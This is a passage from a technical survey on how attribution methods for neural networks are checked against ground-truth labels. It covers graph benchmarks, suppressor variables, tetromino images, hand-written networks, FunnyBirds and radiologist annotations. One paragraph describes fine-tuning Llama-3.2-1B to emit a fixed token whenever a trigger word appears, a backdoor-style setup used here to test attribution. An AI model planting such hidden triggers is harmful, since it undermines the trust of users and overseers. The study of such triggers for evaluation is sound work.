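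Class 0 is still a default class. Every node touches at least one house, so finding one does not help predict the outcome. A network can check for a second house and predict 0 if it finds none. For nodes with outcome 0, the house that the labels mark is then not evidence for the prediction.

The labels also include nodes that don't affect the outcome under the rule. Suppose node v touches house A, and house B begins two steps away. The outcome of v is 0 with or without B, but B's nodes within three steps of v are labelled important. An attribution method that correctly ignored B would lose points. The labelled range depends on the number of layers in the network, so adding a fourth layer would extend it even though the rule hadn't changed. This mismatch is between the labels and the data, and it exists regardless of what the network learns.

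Agarwal and colleagues improved on Ying and colleagues by including random scores as a trivial baseline. They did not include a distance ranking or PageRank, which might do well because each explained node is in or next to a house. A generator also can't guarantee that a network is well trained, so the experimenter has to check each one. On this graph, an accuracy of 67% would be no better than always answering 1.

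### Checking the labels themselves

To check whether planted labels suit a particular network, researchers can treat them as one more attribution and test them without labels. *GInX-Eval* (2023) compares attribution methods with random scores, the true labels and the inverted labels, fine-tuning the network during the test so that it can adapt to graphs with missing edges. If the true labels turned out to be no more informative than the inverted ones, a low score against the true labels would not be a reason to reject a method.

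On the older tasks, tests with and without labels seem to agree. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) measures how often removing an explanation changes the prediction and how often the explanation alone preserves it. On BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of mutagenic molecules, a combination of these two measures ranked methods in much the same order as scoring against the labels did. This is some evidence that the pitfalls do not invalidate every comparison on these datasets, but there are only three, and the edge results on ShapeGGen show that the agreement does not hold everywhere.

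Tortorella (2025) instead starts from what a GNN can learn. The Weisfeiler-Leman procedure gives every node a colour, then repeatedly recolours each node according to its own colour and those of its neighbours. Standard GNNs cannot distinguish nodes that end up with the same colour, so they cannot tell the isolated rings of six and twelve apart. Tortorella uses the colours to search real molecular datasets for motifs that separate the classes. The resulting suite, OpenGraphXAI, has 15 datasets, and its code can generate over 2,000 more. This approach addresses the architecture pitfall directly, but the motifs are still only a proxy for what a trained network uses.

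## Is an input important if it helps only by cancelling noise?

A suppressor is an input that is unrelated to the outcome by itself but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another input. Researchers agree that an accurate model uses it, but they disagree about whether its label should be 1 (important) or 0 (unimportant). This differs from many of the disputes over planted patterns, which arise because a network may not use the pattern that the labels mark.

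*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease whose prevalence is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model predicts better if it adjusts each reading for the patient's age. Age then affects the predictions, although age alone would not help to predict the disease.

### Two inputs, one of them pure noise

Let the outcome z be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let d be normally distributed noise, independent of z, with mean 0 and variance 1. The model receives x1 = z + d and x2 = d. With x2 alone, it can only guess z. With x1 alone, it can use the sign of x1 as its prediction, which is right in 84% of cases. With both, it can compute x1 − x2 = z and is always right.

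The gradient of this model is 1 for x1 and −1 for x2, so the two inputs have equal absolute gradients. If x2 recorded the noise at a third of its size in x1, the best model would be x1 − 3x2, and the suppressor would rank first, with three times the absolute gradient of the input that contains the signal.

The label is (1, 0) if importance requires association with the outcome, and (1, 1) if it requires use by the model. The second label leaves no unimportant input to compare with, so the table also includes x3, a column of random numbers that the model ignores.

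| Absolute scores for x1, x2, x3 | AUROC, association label (1, 0, 0) | AUROC, use label (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Suppressor left out: 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The choice of label therefore determines which attribution scores higher. But the share of attribution mass inside the label favours the attribution that leaves out the suppressor. That attribution gets 1 with both labels, because this measure doesn't penalise omissions, while the gradient gets 0.5 with the association label and 1 with the use label.

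### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues (2014) raised the problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Neuroscientists train linear models on recordings from many sensors and want to know where in the brain the signal comes from. The weights describe how to extract the signal, which includes removing noise, so a sensor that records only noise can have a large weight. Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into an activation pattern, which describes how strongly the extracted signal appears in each input. For a model with one output, the pattern is, up to a scaling factor,

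a = Σw

where w holds the weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Each entry of a is the covariance between one input and the model's output. In the two-input case, x1 has variance 2, x2 has variance 1 and their covariance is 1, so

a1 = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

a2 = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

Researchers who decode brain activity use this conversion. For example, *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies it to find out which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder's decisions.

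An activation pattern can also assign importance to inputs that the model doesn't use. Suppose x3 equals z plus separate noise, and the model still computes x1 − x2. The covariance between x3 and the output is 1, the same as for x1, so the pattern gives both inputs equal importance. In the survey data, observational Shapley values also assigned importance to body mass index, which the model didn't use.

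### The association criterion

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming, Budding and colleagues turned the argument into a criterion for labels: an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They argue that people assume such an association when a method highlights an input. The criterion is necessary but not sufficient, because a model may use only some of the associated inputs. An evaluation should therefore penalize a method only slightly for leaving out the others.

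*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) then derived what popular methods return in a more general version of the two-input case, where the inputs' noise may be only partly correlated. The table gives the results of some of the methods for the simple version, with z = 1 and d = −1.5. Here x1 is −0.5, which points to the wrong class, and x2 is −1.5, which corrects the error.

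| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient; LIME, up to scale | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero; interventional Shapley values | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Observational Shapley values | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Rise in mean squared error when the input is dropped | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in mean squared error when the input is shuffled | 4 | 2 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

(Two formulas in the paper appear to contain errors. The one for the activation pattern omits the variance of the signal, and the one for integrated gradients squares the inputs.)

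Of the measures discussed so far, only the activation pattern gives the suppressor zero. Wilming and colleagues found a few others that do, including FIRM, which measures how much the model's expected output varies with one input. They attribute this result to the measures' use of statistics from the training data. But observational Shapley values use those statistics too, and still give x2 most of the credit in this case. A more specific explanation is that the successful measures relate each input separately to the output or outcome. The criterion also considers inputs one at a time, so these measures satisfy it almost automatically.

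Activation patterns can also miss important inputs. Neither input to an XOR rule is associated with the outcome on its own, so a perfect XOR model has an activation pattern of zero for both, even though the two together fully determine the outcome.

A tiny change to an input can also change whether it counts as important under this criterion. If x2 were 0.01z + d, it would be very weakly associated with the outcome and could count as important, although the best model would hardly change. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors will rarely be perfectly unrelated to the outcome, and that their true importance is then unclear.

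### A linear benchmark

The 2021 paper also tested the criterion on 8-by-8-pixel images. The class determines the sign of a signal in two blobs, at the upper left and lower left. A distractor of random strength affects the upper left and the upper right. The upper-right pixels contain no information about the class, but they help a model estimate how much of the distractor to subtract from the upper left. All pixels also contain correlated noise.

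The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of several signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They scored the attributions by AUROC and by precision at a cut-off that excludes at least 90% of the unimportant pixels. The precision score can still be high when an attribution misses some important pixels.

At the highest signal strength, classification was nearly perfect. For maps that describe the whole dataset, the median AUROC of LIME and two permutation measures levelled off at around 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. Activation patterns, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1; the last two extend activation patterns to neural networks. Some methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, gave much more importance to the pure distractor at the upper right than to the clean signal at the lower left.

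The activation pattern's success is unsurprising, because the labels mark the pixels of the signal pattern, which the method estimates. PatternNet and PatternAttribution also returned nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset. That works when the signal is in the same place in every image, but it is a poor sign for methods meant to explain individual predictions.

### Tetrominoes on smooth backgrounds

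*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to non-linear tasks. Each dataset has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels containing tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. The last column of the table gives the range of average test accuracy across backgrounds and model types.

| Task | What distinguishes the classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background | 86% to 100% |
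| Multiplicative | the same shapes, multiplied with the background | 86% to 100% |
| Moving | a T or an L, placed and rotated at random | 89% to 100% |
| XOR | both shapes, with equal signs in one class and opposite signs in the other | at least 99.9% |

The labels mark the pixels of the shapes. In the first two tasks, they mark both positions in every image, because a missing T is as informative as a visible L. The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a model can use the pixels around a shape to estimate and subtract the noise underneath it. These pixels act as suppressors, and they help the models considerably. On the linear task, a linear classifier reached 89.7% accuracy with independent noise and 100% with smoothed noise, even though the signal had a lower weight in the smoothed images.

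Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on a linear classifier (for the linear task only), a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They compared the methods with four baselines that don't use the model: random numbers, the image itself, and two edge-detection filters, Sobel and Laplace. One of their measures is the share of attribution mass inside the label. Another is based on the earth mover's distance, the average distance the attribution mass must travel to match the label. They divide this by the largest distance in the image, about 89 pixels, and subtract the result from 1. Small shifts therefore lower the score only slightly, and an attribution with exactly the right shape but 10 pixels away still scores 0.89.

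No method was best in every case, and many often did not clearly beat the baselines. With smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly every attribution method on the moving and XOR tasks. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task and best on XOR, but worse when the shapes moved. Networks with similar accuracy could have very different attribution scores.

Scores were usually lower with smoothed noise than with independent noise, which Clark and colleagues attribute to suppressors. However, they also adjusted the signal strength separately for each background to reach at least 80% accuracy. In the moving task, the signal had a weight of 0.575 with independent noise and only 0.375 with smoothed noise, so fainter shapes may explain part of the drop. The XOR task avoids this problem because the weight was 0.1 for both backgrounds.

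The XOR task doesn't satisfy the association criterion, though. Each shape is positive in half of the images in each class, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Clark and colleagues state that their labels are equivalent to the criterion here, but the labels depend on a clause they added, which also allows inputs associated with the outcome "by construction". The clause is sensible, but it means that we can no longer tell from the data alone which inputs are important.

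The edge filters' success also needs a caveat, because the shapes have fairly sharp outlines on a smooth background and a filter that compares each pixel with its neighbours finds them easily. Clark and colleagues themselves advise caution about the moving task because its shapes are so conspicuous.

### Attempts to remove suppressors

In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tried removing the correlations before training. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the inputs uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. On a small version of XAI-TRIS, three of the five transformations brought average scores on smoothed backgrounds almost up to the level for independent noise, but the improvement varied widely between attribution methods.

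Whitening doesn't eliminate the suppressor in the two-input case. Sphering, one of the three successful transformations, replaces x2 with (3x2 − x1)/√5, which contains some of the signal. The best model then gives the second input half the weight of the first, instead of equal weight. The researchers also trained a new model on the transformed data, so the attributions don't explain the original model.

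Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, keep the model and correct the attribution. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model around one case, as LIME does, and then converts its weights into an activation pattern using nearby training data. They illustrate it with three inputs:

x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d, x3 = d

The outcome is the sign of s1 × s2, so x3 is a suppressor in a task that resembles XOR. The best model takes the sign of (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3). If s1 = 1 and s2 = 3, the gradient of this product is (3, 1, −2), which ranks the suppressor x3 above x2 by magnitude. The activation pattern is proportional to (3, 1, 0), so it gives x3 zero importance and keeps both interacting inputs.

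That calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset, but the method gives more weight to data near the case. If it used only very close neighbours, the inputs would be almost uncorrelated within that group, and the suppressor would regain its score. The method therefore depends on a neighbourhood small enough for a linear fit but large enough to preserve the correlations.

On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on the XOR and moving tasks. But on the moving task with smoothed backgrounds, it did no better than the edge filters. The filters lost their advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack clear edges. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings against the ground-truth labels, which a user with real data could not do.

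*Feature salience* (2026) examines whether association with the outcome drives attributions. Its measures include the share of importance that falls on a watermark, and it concludes in its full title that salience rather than "task-informativeness" drives explanations.

### Suppressor or interaction?

A suppressor and an XOR input look alike in one respect: each is unrelated to the outcome alone and becomes informative once another input is known. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that telling such cases apart requires knowledge of what causes what. They accept that an association test on single inputs is not enough. (Their counterexample, the product of two variables that are each 0 or 1, doesn't work, because either variable alone changes the expected product. XOR does work.)

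Their main example is a blood test for diabetes in a patient who has eaten breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is coded as 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A glucose reading of 140 implies a 94% probability of diabetes after 60 grams of carbohydrates, but only 2% after 100 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Observational Shapley values therefore show carbohydrates as lowering the probability of diabetes. A reader could easily conclude that a big breakfast protects against the disease.

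Glucose is a collider, a variable with two causes. Once its value is known, information about one cause changes the probability of the other. Martin and Haufe's version of Shapley values treats the other inputs as if an experimenter had set them. If someone sets the glucose level, it no longer depends on carbohydrates or diabetes, so carbohydrates don't help predict diabetes and get a score of zero. In the XOR task, the inputs cause the outcome, so after one is set, the other still helps predict the outcome, and both keep their credit.

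This gives a principled reason to label XOR inputs 1 and suppressors 0. It requires a causal diagram, which the designer of a synthetic benchmark has but most users of real data don't. The scores are defined by the outcome rather than by a particular trained model's output, so they describe the data.

### Which label suits which purpose?

The main objection to the association criterion is that an attribution should describe the model, including the suppressors it uses. In the two-input case, if the sensor for x2 fails and always returns zero, the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 84%. A developer who has seen an attribution of zero for x2 would have no reason to monitor that sensor. Chen and colleagues recommend that attributions be true to the model, which also supports labelling x2 as important.

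The 2021 paper concedes that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging. It objects, however, that correlated inputs don't vary independently in the data, so changing one alone reveals little about how the model behaves in normal use. That is a fair criticism of many removal tests, but a failed sensor does change one input alone. Gjølbye and colleagues also want suppressors to score zero, yet they build their method on the model's output. They note that using the true outcome would "explain the task, not the model".

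The association label suits scientific discovery, because a researcher looking for signs of a disease would waste effort on an input that only cancels noise. The use label suits debugging and audits. In an example from the 2021 paper, a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of one of its markers differs by sex, so a good model uses sex to adjust the reading. A clinician who sees sex highlighted may wrongly conclude that it is related to the disease, but an auditor checking whether the model uses sex needs to see it highlighted. The paper's suggestion, to keep only inputs that are both associated with the outcome and highlighted by a conventional method, would protect the clinician from this mistake but hide the model's use of sex from the auditor.

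## Can labels be derived from what the model does?

The labels for synthetic tables and planted patterns come from the rule that generated the data, but a trained model may have learned a different rule. So if an attribution scores badly, an experimenter can't tell whether the attribution method or the model is at fault. Amir Hossein Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it*.

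Removal tests have the same problem. Suppose LIME correctly highlights a bird's body, but the network still classifies the picture as "bird" after the experimenter deletes those pixels, because its outputs are unpredictable on damaged pictures. The test would penalise LIME for the network's error. Retraining the network on damaged pictures makes its outputs more reliable, but the test is then run on a different network.

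A simple precaution is to check that the model has learned the rule before scoring any explanation. *AIDE* (2024), a paper on explaining predictions through training examples, does this for planted rules such as "all French messages are spam" by measuring accuracy on the test messages each rule covers. But accuracy alone can't show which of several equally good clues the model used. Two stronger remedies are writing the model by hand and measuring how a trained model responds when part of its input changes.

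### Models that can be read directly

According to Akhavan Rahnama, only labels taken from interpretable models avoid the blame problem. A logistic regression, for example, adds up its weighted inputs to get the log-odds of an outcome, so each input's contribution is its weight times its value. If the weights are 2 and −1 and the inputs are 1 and 3, the contributions are 2 and −3. Some benchmarks use the weights themselves as labels. Those labels would rank the first input higher in every case, even though the second input's contribution is larger in magnitude here.

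*Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (Riccardo Guidotti, 2021) replaces trained models with artificial classifiers, some of which follow explicit rules. If a rule approves a loan when income is above one threshold and debt is below another, income and debt are the important inputs for the applicants it approves.

For formulas, Guidotti's Seneca-RC procedure finds the point on the decision boundary nearest to the case and uses the formula's slopes there as labels. Suppose the outcome is 1 when x1² + x2² is above 4. The boundary point nearest to (3, 0) is (2, 0), where the slopes are 4 and 0, so only x1 counts as important. These labels suit a classifier that computes the formula itself, but in the mismatch described earlier, Akhavan Rahnama applied them to a logistic regression trained on noisy data.

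*Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) also uses rules as classifiers, 1,000 in total, each with 2, 4, 6 or 8 conditions. The five algorithms under test return rules instead of scores, so a returned rule can match the classifier exactly, include unnecessary conditions or miss a necessary one.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that rule-based classifiers can only test attribution methods that need just a model's inputs and outputs. Gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation also use a network's internal calculations, so testing them requires an actual network.

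### A network that counts colours

Zhang and colleagues argue for hand-written networks partly because, in their experiment, a trained network did not use the objects in the centre of the image. The training set had only two images, one per class. The network classified both correctly from the edge objects alone, but did no better than chance from the central objects alone. With so little data, it could fit the training set without using both objects, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen, but not that it is common.

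They therefore set a network's weights by hand. The network receives a picture with patches of several colours on a dark grey background and reports which patch colour covers the most pixels. Its basic operation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For whole-number colour values, it works in four steps:

1. Check whether x is greater than i, using I₍>i₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)). If x is greater, the two inner terms differ by 1 and the result is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
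2. Check whether x equals N, using I_N(x) = ReLU(I₍>N−1₎(x) − I₍>N₎(x)).
3. Check whether a pixel (r, g, b) has the target colour (R, G, B), using C = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2). This is 1 only if all three values match.
4. Add up C over all pixels to get a score for each colour, then turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.

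Suppose there are two target colours, and an image has three orange pixels and two blue ones. The scores are 3 and 2, so the probability of "orange" is e³/(e³ + e²), or 0.73. Changing an orange pixel to the background colour lowers this to 0.50, while changing a blue one raises it to 0.88. The labels are therefore positive for orange pixels, negative for blue ones and zero for the background.

A second version of the network has extra channels that respond erratically to any colour outside the designed set, which mimics how trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs.

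Zhang and colleagues scored attributions by F1, adapted to continuous scores, with 0.5 as the pass mark:

| Method | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | if the sign doesn't matter | on positive or negative contributions alone |
| LIME | with segments from SAM or Quickshift | with segments from Felzenszwalb's algorithm |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | with the true background colour as baseline | with an incorrect baseline, such as black |
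| Grad-CAM | on positive contributions, with smoothed labels | not designed to show negative contributions |

Integrated gradients and occlusion have an advantage in these results because their baseline is the true background colour. Integrated gradients therefore gives every background pixel exactly zero, whatever the network does, and occlusion replaces background pixels with identical ones. The methods would not have this advantage on ordinary photographs, where no single colour marks the irrelevant pixels.

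The researchers also used the network to check removal tests. Insertion adds pixels in order of their scores and measures how quickly the prediction recovers. The Spearman correlation between its ranking of attribution methods and the label-based ranking was 0.42, but only 0.02 when the network responded erratically to unfamiliar colours. For deletion, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. Erratic responses to unfamiliar inputs can therefore make a removal test misleading, although insertion agreed only moderately with the labels even without them.

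### Unit tests for attribution methods

Programmers use unit tests to check one small piece of software at a time. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to attribution methods by pairing synthetic tables with hand-written networks that each have one distinctive behaviour. In the conflict test, a switch c cancels the effect of another input x. In the interaction test, the switch changes the weight of x.

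The researchers derive the labels for these tests by setting inputs to zero one after another and recording each change in the output. The order matters, and it differs between the two tests. They remove c first in the conflict test but x first in the interaction test. Here is an example with x = 2 and c switched on:

| Model | Their labels for x and c | Opposite order | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
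| Conflict: 3x, or 0 if c is on | 6, −6 | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |
| Interaction: x, or 3x if c is on | 6, 0 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |

In the conflict test, integrated gradients gives both inputs zero, because the hand-written network's output is flat once c cancels x. This counts as a failure, but the same result would score perfectly if the order were reversed. In the interaction test, integrated gradients matches the labels exactly, while Shapley values are penalised for giving c some credit. Both rankings would reverse in this example if the experimenter reversed the order. Knowing exactly how a network works therefore doesn't determine how to divide credit between inputs that act together.

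The next table gives mean squared errors (lower is better) for these tests and for a network that computes OR, which is true if at least one input is true. The trained networks learned the same tasks from data.

| Method | Conflict: hand-written | Conflict: trained | Interaction: hand-written | Interaction: trained | OR: hand-written | OR: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
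| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| LIME with a linear fit | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.064 | 0.063 |

One test revealed a problem with the version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular library of attribution methods. Some inputs in this test add the same amount to every class score, for example raising the scores from (2, 1) to (7, 6). This doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so these inputs should get zero attribution. Captum's DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9, while the other methods had none.

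DeepLIFT's inventors recommend explaining the pre-softmax class scores and then subtracting the average contribution across classes. An input that adds 5 to every score then has a contribution of zero. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied this correction when explaining the probabilities but not when explaining the scores. Explaining the scores without the correction reduced the error to 0.99, and adding the correction eliminated the error.

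This is a good argument for hand-written models. On a trained network, the uncorrected software had an error of only 0.002, similar to the other methods' errors, so the same test on trained networks would probably not have revealed the problem.

### Do hand-written networks behave like trained ones?

The main objection to hand-written networks is that a method may fail on them for reasons that rarely arise in practice. The results above partly support this. On the OR task, the error of gradient times input was about 50 times as large on the hand-written network as on the trained one. Gradient methods also did worse on the hand-written network in the conflict test. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the conflict over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish completely.

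The colour-counting network also responds more abruptly than trained networks usually do. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the background colour, (20, 20, 20), to the pixel's own colour. If that colour is orange, (255, 127, 0), the orange detector stays at zero for the first 99.7% of the line and rises to 1 over the last 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues matched the size of a small conventional network, with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, but acknowledge that theirs doesn't fully resemble a trained one.

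They reply that a single failure refutes the claim that a method works for every network of a given type. This is logically sound, and they acknowledge that passing the test doesn't prove a method faithful. But most users need only a method that works for their own network, and failure on an artificial counterexample is weak evidence of whether it will.

Lee and colleagues also tried a middle ground between writing a model by hand and training one. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to answer with one fixed token whenever a prompt contained an unusual trigger word. Two versions did this every time, but removing one token at a time gave a score of 1.00 for attribution to the trigger word in one version and 0.08 in the other. The version with the higher score had lost much of its general ability, solving 8% of a set of maths problems compared with 51% for the other. The reason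 for the low score remains unclear, so it could still reflect either an error in the attribution method or the way the model produces its answer.

### Birds with removable parts

The other remedy keeps the trained model and measures its response to a change in the input. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50,500 rendered images of 50 artificial bird species, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The researchers can render the same bird without its beak and measure how much the beak affects the network's score for the species.

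They include birds with missing parts in the training data so that these images are familiar to the network. If a bird without its beak could be one of several species, the training target gives each equal probability. Training on these images addresses the problem Zhang and colleagues demonstrated with unfamiliar colours.

The researchers added up an attribution's scores within each part and computed the Spearman correlation between these totals and the effects of removing each part. All 24 combinations of network and explanation method they tested had weak correlations, even though many identified the important areas fairly well. Integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network.

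BagNet, a network designed to be easier to explain, had the highest overall score, which includes other measures besides this one. It processes small patches separately and adds up the results, so removing one part at a time suits it especially well. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes a simplified model that processes each part individually, which the real network may not do.

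### When either of two parts is enough

Measuring an input's importance by removing it alone fails when inputs are redundant. Suppose a model returns 1 if either of two inputs is on, and both are on. Removing either one changes nothing, so both get an importance of 0, although removing both would change the output to 0. If the model instead requires both inputs, removing either one lowers the output by 1, so each gets an importance of 1, although removing both also lowers the output by only 1.

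| Model, with both inputs on | Importance from removing one at a time | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| x1 OR x2 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| x1 AND x2 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

FunnyBirds probably has a lot of redundancy. Its 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 wings allow 2,592 combinations, and its 50 species are a random sample of these. Only 21 other combinations differ from a given bird in exactly one part. By a rough calculation, about two-thirds of the species differ from every other species in at least two parts, so any four parts are enough to identify them.

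A network that had learned the training task perfectly would still recognise such a bird with full confidence if any one part were removed. If importance were measured by the drop in probability, every part would therefore have an importance of zero. Hesse and colleagues use the raw class score, which can fall even if the probability doesn't, so their measurements need not all be zero. But the training that makes missing parts familiar also trains the network to recognise birds without them.

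Another of their measures handles redundancy better by listing every set of parts that is sufficient to identify the species and comparing the explanation with the set that fits best, much like the best-match rule for molecules with two benzene rings. This measure relies on the network's accuracy as evidence that the network uses at least one of these sets, but it can't show which one.

### From birds to outlines and tables

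Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the approach to other kinds of data. They define the importance of part j as

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

where f is the trained model. Each pixel of a part gets the same value. These labels describe the model whatever it has learned, so they remain valid even if it is inaccurate. That matters here, because their time-series model had an F1 score of only 0.63. Labels based on the data would be hard to trust for such a model.

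They turn the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which leaves 47 distinguishable species. To make time series, they trace each silhouette's outline and record each point's distance from a fixed centre, giving up to 1,251 values. To remove a wing, they delete it from the picture and trace the outline again.

Removing a part can change the length of the outline, which moves later points to different time steps. Keeping the centre fixed preserves these points' distances from the centre but not their positions in the series. Some of the change in the model's output may therefore come from the shift instead of the missing part.

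On the time series, RISE performed best. It hides random stretches of the input and records the model's output. Its histogram similarity to the labels was 0.52, compared with 0.44 for LIME. Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that treated every time step as a separate input, scored 0.007.

Tables have no parts to delete, and replacing a value with zero might create an unusual row. The researchers therefore restrict each of three inputs to steps of 1/100 between 0 and 1 and lower one input at a time by a single step. They trained a network to predict whether

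0.5 sin(πx1/2) + 0.25 sin(πx2/2) + 0.125 sin(πx3/2) > 0.6

and obtained these similarities:

| Method | Histogram similarity |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.980 |
| LORE | 0.784 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

LORE explains a prediction with rules, which the researchers converted into importance scores.

### A label that is also an attribution

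The gradient's near-perfect score follows almost directly from how the labels are defined. Changing an input by 1/100 changes the output by about 1/100 of the slope, and rescaling the scores to sum to 1 removes the factor of 1/100, so the label is nearly the gradient. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and LIME all used zero as the baseline or replacement value, so they measured the effect of a much larger change.

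The size of this effect is easy to check for a model that simply returns the sum of the three sine terms. Take the case (0.9, 0.5, 0.1):

| Shares of importance | x1 | x2 | x3 | Similarity to the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label: lower the input by 1/100 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gradient | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Set the input to zero | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The first input contributes most to the sum, but its sine curve is nearly flat at 0.9, so a small change there has little effect. Both attributions are exact, but they measure different things. If the labels had recorded the effect of setting inputs to zero, the method in the last row would have scored perfectly and the gradient would have scored 0.49. The published ranking is therefore weak evidence that the gradient explains tables better than LIME does.

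The bird labels are circular in a similar way. They come from removing a part and recording the change in the output, which is occlusion, so an occlusion method that removed the same parts would get a perfect score by definition. Many of the labels in XAI-Units also come from setting inputs to zero. Such benchmarks measure how closely other methods approximate occlusion, but they can't show that occlusion is the right standard.

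Hesse and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that explanations should approximate the model's causal structure and that interventions reveal causes. This is reasonable if a user wants to know how the model's output would change without a beak. The benchmark is then a useful test of methods that estimate this effect, which users need because they usually can't remove an object cleanly from a real photograph. It is less suitable for someone who wants to know which evidence the network found, since redundant evidence may be assigned no importance.

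For birds with five removable parts, the experimenter could reduce the redundancy problem by rendering all 32 combinations of present and missing parts. The model's outputs on these images are enough to compute exact Shapley values, which would share the credit between redundant parts. Using those values as labels would make Shapley values the standard by definition, so the experimenter would still have to decide what the labels should measure.

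## What does agreement with an expert's annotation show?

In real data, where no formula determines the outcome, people can mark the important inputs. A radiologist might outline the diseased part of an X-ray, or a reader might highlight the words that justify a verdict on a film. Researchers then measure how much an attribution overlaps with these marks. This overlap measures plausibility, and it is evidence of faithfulness only if the model uses what the expert marked.

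### From marks to labels

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2021) introduced CheXlocalize, a set of chest X-rays with outlines of ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined every finding that the dataset already listed as present. Their outlines depended on the instructions, which for medical devices told them to include pacemakers and tubes but ignore the wires of heart monitors. If a network used those wires to predict serious illness, an attribution that correctly highlighted them would score lower against the outlines.

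Many datasets mark findings with boxes, which also enclose healthy tissue. ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays, has 984 boxes. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) reports that a single radiologist drew each box after seeing the name of the finding, which software had extracted from the written report.

When several annotators mark the same image, the experimenter has to merge their marks. Suppose one annotator marks 60 pixels and another marks 40, with 30 in common. The union has 70 pixels and the intersection has 30. An attribution that selects exactly the second annotator's pixels has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.57 against the union, but a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1 against the intersection. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) uses the union, which favours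 methods that highlight large areas.

### Pneumonia and collapsed lungs

In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) compared the outputs of five attribution methods with boxes that experts had drawn around pneumonia. They then replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. An attribution that stays the same throughout cannot depend on what the network learned.

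Grad-CAM's maps changed the most. Three other methods matched the boxes almost as well as before: the plain gradient, a smoothed version of integrated gradients, and XRAI, which uses integrated gradients to rank whole regions of an image. Their results also changed little when the researchers flipped training labels at random and retrained the network.

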